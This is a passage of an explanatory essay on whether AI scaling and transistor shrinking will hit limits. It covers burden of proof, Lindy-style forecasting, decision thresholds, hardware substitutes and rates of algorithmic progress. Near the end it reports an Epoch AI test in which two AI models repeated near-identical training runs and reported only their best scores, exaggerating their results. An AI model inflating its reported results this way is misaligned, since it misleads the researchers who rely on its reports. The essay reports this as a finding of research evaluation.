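It also matters who has the evidence. Gordon and colleagues note that civil courts may place the burden of proof on the party with better access to the evidence. AI companies know how much compute they used and how their models' loss changed, while outsiders usually don't. A sceptic can hardly be expected to prove that OpenAI's returns on compute have fallen while the company withholds the relevant data.

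In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (2007), the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford doubt that the legal idea suits ordinary discussion at all. A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict. People discussing a question often just want to know how much more or less to believe something, which requires no threshold. Walton and Macagno disagree, and argue that everyday arguments share enough of the structure of legal ones for the same distinctions to help.

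On the Bayesian view that Hahn and Oaksford favour, both sides start with some probability and change it as evidence comes in. This makes it possible to say how much an unsuccessful search for a limit is worth. Suppose you give a 50% chance that a barrier lies within the next three orders of magnitude. If there is one, researchers had a 30% chance of finding signs of it by now. They have found none, so the probability falls to

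(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

If they had had a 90% chance of finding it, the probability would fall to 9%. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) defends this kind of reasoning as legitimate, though often weak. It is probably weak for language models, because without a theory of where a barrier would come from, researchers don't know what signs to look for.

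### A rule for trends that nobody understands

Carlini's example of six orders of magnitude and then three more has a simple formal answer if we know only how far the trend has gone. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of the rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, as the physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Gott saw no reason to think that he was visiting at a special time, so there was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of the wall's life. In that case, its remaining life would be between a third of its age and three times its age, or between 2⅔ and 24 years. The wall fell 20 years later, within that range.

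More generally, suppose that a trend has lasted x, and that the present is equally likely to be at any point in its life. It will last at least y more if the part already over is no more than x/(x + y) of the whole, and the chance of that is

x/(x + y).

For Carlini's trend, this is 6/(6 + 3), or two-thirds. Laplace's rule, applied earlier to Moore's law and scaling laws with time counted in years, would give 7/10.

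Alexander applies the same rule, which he calls Lindy's law, to AI progress in general. If AI has been improving dramatically for seven years, the chance that the trend ends within another two is 2/9, or 22%. He argues that anyone who expects progress to stop before some level of ability must either explain what drives it and why it will stop, or treat AI as a mystery and accept the rule.

A trend's survival can count in its favour even if nothing about the trend gets stronger with age. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the effect appears even when the risk of ending is constant, if nobody knows how large that risk is. Suppose that a trend has either a 5% or a 50% chance of breaking in each order of magnitude, with both equally likely. At the outset, it has a 49% chance of lasting three orders of magnitude. If it has already lasted six, it very probably has the 5% risk, and its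 chance of lasting three more is 84%.

Ord also distinguishes a Lindy effect found in actual lifespans from one that comes from our ignorance. The two-thirds figure for scaling reflects our ignorance rather than a measured property of language models, so it should change as soon as someone learns more about them.

### How the answer changes with the unit

The rule gives different answers for the same forecast depending on how we measure the trend. The table shows the chance that training compute can grow another thousandfold while the scaling trend continues.

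| Unit | So far | Still to go | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude, with Carlini's figures | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Doublings, with Carlini's figures | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Orders of magnitude, from Kaplan and colleagues' fit | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| Years since 2020, if compute grows 5x a year | 6 | 4.3 | 58% |
| Years since 2020, if spending stays fixed | 6 | 17 | 26% |
| Arithmetic operations, as a multiple of today's largest run | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |

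Measuring in doublings instead of orders of magnitude makes no difference, because both numbers grow by the same factor. Measuring in years does change the result, because the trend needn't cover the same number of orders of magnitude each year. The last row is the most extreme, since the trend has covered only a thousandth of the distance to the target if we count single operations.

The same problem arises with training compute itself. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that it grew by about eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, and projects three more by 2030. The chance of that was 8/11, or 73%, if measured in orders of magnitude, but 11/18, or 61%, if measured in years.

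One argument for counting in orders of magnitude is that a scaling law relates equal multiples of compute to equal percentage changes in loss. Another is that counting years confuses how fast spending grows with whether larger models work better. The fall from 58% to 26% in the table comes entirely from slower spending. But the rule does not specify a unit, so Alexander's default is less firm than it seems. A sceptic could accept the rule and still dispute what to count.

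### Why a known mechanism overrides the rule

Caves (2008) raises a more basic objection. Gott's reasoning works for something chosen at random whose age we don't know. Once we know its age, the forecast depends on what we already believed about how long such things last. Gott's formula follows only if the probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T², a distribution with no particular time scale. So Caves would use the formula only for things that have no identifiable time scale.

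Dogs have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would die sooner, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott could expect to gain $3,000 under his rule, but he declined to bet. By 2008 all six dogs had died without doubling their 1999 ages.

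Transistors have an identifiable length scale. Gott's rule, like Laplace's, gives Moore's law an 86% chance of lasting ten more years. Ten more years of doubling every two years would put 32 times as many transistors in the same area. If that came from shrinking length and width equally, the gate pitch would have to fall from 48 nm to

48/√32 ≈ 8.5 nm.

Each transistor has to fit its channel and its contacts into that distance, and imec doesn't expect the channel alone to be shorter than 10 nm until the 2040s. Stacking can recover only some of the density, so anyone who knows these figures should put the chance far below 86%.

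We also have estimates of some limits on language models, including how much human text exists, how much power a site can supply and how much the largest companies can spend. Forecasters should use these estimates instead of any general rule. The rule is useful only for what we can't yet explain, such as whether the power law will hold at much larger scales and whether lower loss will keep bringing new abilities.

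Someone who expects AI progress to stall must also argue that researchers won't soon find something better than language models, because a limit on language models would stop AI only until they did. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the same rule to how long that would take. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, chance of an equally important invention within three years. This figure is at least as uncertain as the others, because it depends on which inventions count as equally important.

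### Whether to wait for proof

Waiting for proof is also a decision, and it can do harm. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, compares choosing a legal standard to a doctor's choice of when to treat. The doctor considers how likely the patient is to have the disease, how much treatment helps the sick, and how much it harms the healthy. A safe cure for a fatal disease is worth giving on slight evidence, but a dangerous operation requires much more.

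*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) similarly derives the threshold for a guilty verdict by having the judge minimise expected costs. In the simplest case, an action costs K and brings a benefit G only if a forecast comes true, so it is worth taking when the forecast's probability is greater than K/G.

Here are two invented examples. A government can spend $1 billion preparing for much more capable AI, which would prevent $20 billion of damage if scaling continues. It should prepare if the probability that scaling continues is above 1/20, or 5%. A developer can spend $140 billion on a training system that will earn $200 billion if scaling continues and nothing if it doesn't. The developer should build only if that probability is above 70%.

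At a probability of two-thirds, the government should prepare but the developer shouldn't build, and this can be so even when they agree completely about the evidence. The choice between orders of magnitude and years also matters only to the developer, which should build at 73% but not at 58%. The government should prepare even at 26%.

The same reasoning applies to claims of a limit. A government that cancels its preparations because it believes language models must hit a limit needs to be more than 95% sure that they will. A company can justify a small budget for research into alternatives to language models without believing that a limit is likely.

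Waiting makes sense when better evidence is on its way and the delay does little harm. Developers already do this when they train a series of increasingly large small models before paying for a large one. If a prediction fails at a hundredth of the final size, they find out at little expense. But anyone waiting for proof that scaling will never stop, or that it must, could wait forever.

### What a claim of a limit should contain

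A useful claim about a limit includes a mechanism, a measurable threshold and a date. Few claims so far include all three.

| Claimed limit | Mechanism | Measurable line | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon channels can't get much shorter | Electrons tunnel from source to drain | About 5 nm | After imec reaches 10 nm, in the 2040s |
| Training runs will outgrow public text | People have written a finite amount | About 400 trillion effective tokens | 2028 (2026 to 2032) |
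| Text alone can't teach a model that objects move with a table | No text spells it out | Correct answers to such questions | None |
| Something will stop exponential progress in language models (Carlini) | Unknown | None | None |

The claim about text is the best specified of those about language models, though it concerns only one training method. LeCun gave no date for his claim about the table, but he named something he said a model would never do, so the claim could be tested and was found to be wrong. Carlini admits that his own expectation has none of the three parts.

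Carlini asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to a specific line, and to change their minds if a model crosses it. Walton and Macagno similarly argue for fixing the issue at the start of an argument, because otherwise the two sides can pass the burden of proof back and forth indefinitely. Carlini has also offered to write a paper with anyone who can list tasks that people find trivial and that no model will solve in the near future. He gave the models a 70% chance of winning.

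A sceptic could make an equally testable claim about loss. With the original Chinchilla constants, increasing training compute from 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP should lower the loss by about 0.016. With the refitted constants, it should fall by about 0.009. Because these estimates differ, a developer would first have to fit the law to its own smaller runs, keeping its methods and test text the same. The sceptic might then predict that by 2030 the actual fall will be less than half the fall calculated from the fitted law, because the remaining patterns are too rare in the training data to learn. A fall close to the calculated value would refute the prediction. If the sceptic's explanation is right, adding more text containing those patterns should restore the trend.

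## What could replace smaller transistors or larger language models?

Chip makers already sell several partial substitutes for smaller transistors, but most proposed replacements for language models are still experiments. Better training methods could help with either limit, because they let a developer get the same result with fewer operations or a better result from a model of the same size. Estimates of how fast those methods improve range from 1.6x to 60x a year, and some of the improvement appears only when developers also use more compute.

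### Substitutes for smaller transistors

Besides the CFETs and two-dimensional materials that chip makers plan for later nodes, engineers are working on ways to fit in more transistors, move data faster or use less energy.

| Substitute | What it mainly relieves | Possible gain | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked dies and wafers | Density, data movement | Twice the density for twice the layers | On sale |
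| Circuits built directly on top of each other | Density, data movement | As above, with denser connections | Three layers in a laboratory |
| Wafer-scale processors | Data movement | Thousands of times the memory bandwidth | On sale |
| Optical links | Energy used to move data | 3.5x in network switches, according to Nvidia | Standard between racks, newer inside chip packages |
| Optical computing | Energy used for arithmetic | Unclear once conversion is included | Mostly experimental |
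| Reversible computing | Energy | No known minimum, but at the cost of speed | Test circuits |

Shivam's *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing* compares several ways manufacturers can stack processors. TSMC can bond whole wafers together, which gives many short connections between layers, but a faulty circuit in one layer can spoil the circuit above it. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work, only 81% of two-layer chips and 66% of four-layer chips will work. Intel's Foveros method stacks smaller dies instead. Intel can make each die in whichever process suits it and test it before stacking, but data still has to cross from one die to another.

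Researchers at the University of Illinois build each layer of circuits directly on the one below, so the connections between layers can be nearly as dense as those within a layer. Ordinary silicon processing needs temperatures of up to 1,000 °C, which would damage the layers underneath. The Illinois team instead transferred silicon sheets about 10 nm thick and kept the temperature below 200 °C. They stacked three layers, and nearly all of the circuits worked.

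Stacking transistors in layers can't replace Moore's law for long. To match ten years of doubling every two years, a chip would need 32 layers, and the heat from all of them would have to escape through the same surface. Flash memory already has more than 200 layers, but only a small part of it is active at any moment. Each layer also needs its own processing steps, so stacking lowers the cost of a transistor much less than shrinking did.

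### Moving data faster

Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into many chips, which customers then connect with slower wires. The American company Cerebras keeps the wafer whole and routes signals around the faulty parts. According to Jacobs's *The microchip era may be ending*, its WSE-3 has four trillion transistors and 7,000 times the memory bandwidth of leading conventional chips. The WSE-3 has 50 times as many transistors as an H100 on about 57 times the area, so its advantage comes from keeping data on the wafer, not from packing transistors more densely.

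High memory bandwidth speeds up a trained model because the chip has to read every parameter the model uses for each token it generates. If the model uses 35 billion parameters at one byte each, an Nvidia B200, with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, can generate at most about 230 tokens a second for one user. Splitting the model among several chips can raise that limit. thezvi reports in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI planned to offer the model on Cerebras hardware at 750 tokens a second, with limited capacity at first.

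Wafer-scale chips are still limited by memory, because they rely on SRAM, whose cells have almost stopped shrinking. The WSE-3 holds about 44 gigabytes in SRAM, so a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need 23 wafers. Tesla tried a similar approach in its Dojo project and gave it up.

Light can carry data over long distances with less energy than electrical wires. A circuit has to charge a wire's whole length to send a bit through it, so the energy rises with distance. With light, most of the energy goes into converting the signal at each end. Data centres therefore adopted optical fibre for their longer connections first, and manufacturers are now moving the conversion closer to the chip. In 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts in the same package as the chip, which it said would be 3.5 times as energy-efficient.

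Computing with light is much harder. Beams can multiply numbers by interfering with each other, but one beam can't easily switch another on or off. Perkowitz points out in *The physics of novel computation* that light is also difficult to store. An optical processor therefore has to keep converting data to and from electronic form, which uses up some of the energy it saves.

Perkowitz also describes magnetic memory that keeps its data without power. Car and aircraft makers already use it, and in 2026 researchers performed logic inside small arrays of it, so the data didn't have to travel to a processor. Intel's Loihi chips imitate the brain by computing only when a signal arrives. In a 2025 test, one multiplied matrices with three times the throughput of a standard graphics processor and half the energy. Perkowitz expects many such devices will never be widely used, because the industry has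 invested so heavily in ordinary chips, but thinks some could work alongside those chips as accelerators.

### Using less energy

Reversible computing is the only substitute here that could use less energy than Landauer's bound. An ordinary AND gate loses information, since an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. A reversible computer works out an answer, copies it, then runs backwards to return its memory to its starting state without erasing anything. This takes about twice as many steps and more memory.

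The circuit also has to move its charge slowly. If it charges a wire of capacitance C to voltage V all at once, it wastes ½CV² as heat. If it raises the voltage gradually over a time T, through a resistance R, it wastes only about

(RC/T) × CV².

When T is ten times RC, the loss is 0.1CV², a fifth of the usual amount. Making T ten times longer again cuts the loss to 0.01CV².

At today's prices, giving up speed to save energy costs far more than it saves. Jacobs puts the price of a leading Nvidia chip at about $30,000. If it draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of power cost about $5,600. Ten chips that each ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation could do the same work and save about $5,000 in electricity, but at the same price per chip, the nine extra chips would cost $270,000. Reversible chips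 would have to be far cheaper, or power far scarcer, before many developers wanted them.

Superconducting circuits also need little energy per operation, but they have to stay at about 4 K. Perkowitz reports that removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes hundreds of watts, which can cancel the whole saving.

### Alternatives to language models

Many critics of language models think the models learn too little from each example. Transformer makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Its writer qualified for a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised driving, while Waymo's software has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the software has had over 130,000 times as much practice. The comparison overstates people's advantage, because they have years of experience of the physical world before they start to drive.

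LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing world models. His design, called JEPA, doesn't predict missing words or pixels directly. It converts the visible part of a scene, x, and the hidden part, y, into lists of numbers, and learns to predict one list from the other by minimising

‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖²,

where E and E′ do the converting and P makes the prediction. The system can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. It could also cheat by converting every scene to the same list, which would make the error zero. Meta's researchers prevent this by making E′ a slowly updated copy of E.

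The best evidence for JEPA comes from robots. Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, followed by about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using it could then move unfamiliar objects on command. It predicted the results of possible actions and chose the one that would bring it closest to the goal. Transformer notes that such planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. AMI Labs hopes to extend it to abstract problems, such as how to enter a new market.

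Other researchers want AI to learn by trial and error, without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way in 2017, well enough to beat the strongest existing programs. But it was given the exact rules and could easily play millions of practice games. A world model might make practice similarly easy for other tasks, if researchers can make one accurate enough.

Neurosymbolic systems, which Marcus recommends, have done well in mathematics. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model suggested extra points and lines for a diagram, and a rule-based program worked out what followed from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. This is good evidence for combining language models with explicit rules, but not for abandoning language models.

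Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and says the field is now in "the age of research again, just with big computers". Here he is giving a judgment about where progress will come from, without identifying a method that outsiders can test. Transformer reports that at least one of the new companies isn't telling anyone what it is working on.

A limit on chips would still affect most of these alternatives, because they also train neural networks on large numbers of processors. V-JEPA 2 even uses transformers. Its main advantage would be that it can learn from video and action, so it depends much less on the supply of text.

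### How fast training methods improve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of each operation by 10 every year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3x a year is near the low end of that range.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which has fallen 5x to 10x a year. It then uses open models to reduce the effect of changing profit margins and subtracts the gains from cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct comparison of earlier models with later ones that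 matched them using less training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any developer has used to reach each level of ability.

| Estimate | Gain a year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6x | 15 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3x | 6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10x (2x to 400x) | 3 |
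| Epoch AI's best guess | 10x (2x to 50x) | 3 |
| MIRI | 60x | 1.7 |

The highest figures probably overstate how fast the best models can improve, because catching up with them is easier than improving on them. A developer can train a small model cheaply on a larger model's answers, but someone has to train the larger model first.

Small samples also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

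Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone could make models 10 times as efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be nearly a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of the difference. In small experiments, Patel and Han also found that data had helped more than model design.

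### Small models that beat large ones

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach cites two of Hooker's examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Hooker found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

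Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama 3, but training it took only about five times as much compute. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens and about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Hooker is still right that something other than scale made the difference. The original Chinchilla formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon (1.88) than for Llama 3 (1.95), so Falcon should have performed better if the two developers had used equally good data and methods. But these examples compare newer small models with older large ones, so they don't show that size has stopped helping. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforms the smaller version.

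### Whether better methods need more compute

Some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so part of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from scaling up. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The improvements to transformers since 2017 that they tested helped about equally at every size, and the total gain from all such changes was less than tenfold.

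When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 levels of compute, the total gain over LSTMs reached 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from switching to transformers and from replacing Kaplan's way of dividing compute with Chinchilla's. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an observer could mistake the growing advantage of one old invention for a stream of new ones. If compute had stopped growing, much of that advantage would not have appeared.

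The extrapolation is very long, since the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of the compute to which their results were extended. Epoch AI extends the transformer's curve to a similar scale and quotes a gain of more than 20,000x. It also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data can help even when compute doesn't increase.

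Researchers may also need compute to find new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half could have been developed with only eight H100s, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. But the compute needed for innovations that took significant resources doubled every year.

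*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that, in its basic model, more research effort can largely make up for a shortage of compute. But it can hardly do so at all in a version where researchers have to experiment at the scale of the largest AI models.

### Whether AI can find better methods

AI models are much better at improving known methods than at inventing new ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for the later phases of training, using 3,000 GPU-hours each. The models had no internet access and had never seen SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

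On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers accounted for that. The model also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best scores, which exaggerated their results. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Owen and Bye point out that a person would therefore have to check all the research an AI does, which reduces its value.

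Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still couldn't match it, so they had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying one out. But this was a single task, and Epoch AI compared the models with a successful human project, though many human projects fail too. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives similar evidence from two unpublished papers, whose authors rejected AI agents' attempts at the same questions.

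AI companies report more success with routine work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model on its own. Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

Pachocki expects more, writing in the essay that disclosed OpenAI's loss figures that "an avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. His reasons are that the company's models suddenly began solving open problems in mathematics and that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

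Mathematics is a hopeful precedent, but it is an easier case because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while the flaws in a promising change to pretraining may appear only in a large, expensive run. Barnett's finding that half of the innovations needed little compute makes Pachocki's forecast more plausible, but Epoch AI's test suggests that 2027 is early.

If AI began to improve its own training methods, progress might sustain itself without more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two conditions for this. AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human tasks don't limit progress. It also has to become efficient quickly enough that a fixed number of chips can do increasing amounts of research. Because ideas get harder to find, each doubling of total research effort has to more than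 double that efficiency.

Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of effort, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would lower the chance of acceleration if they are serious.

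### AI in chip design

AI has also helped engineers use transistors better. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Engineers removed them from the design. AlphaEvolve also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%.

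*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes another gain. In early 2026, an AI system wrote a program for graphics processors that ran more than 15% faster than the best human version. Expert programmers said its strategy resembled theirs but was better executed. By contrast, people invented Muon, an optimizer that the essay describes as a deeper invention and that cut the time of a small training run by 21%.

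These gains come from how circuits and instructions are arranged, and a computer can test those arrangements in simulation. AI might also suggest new materials or transistor shapes, but engineers would have to make them to find out whether they work, and a wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory.
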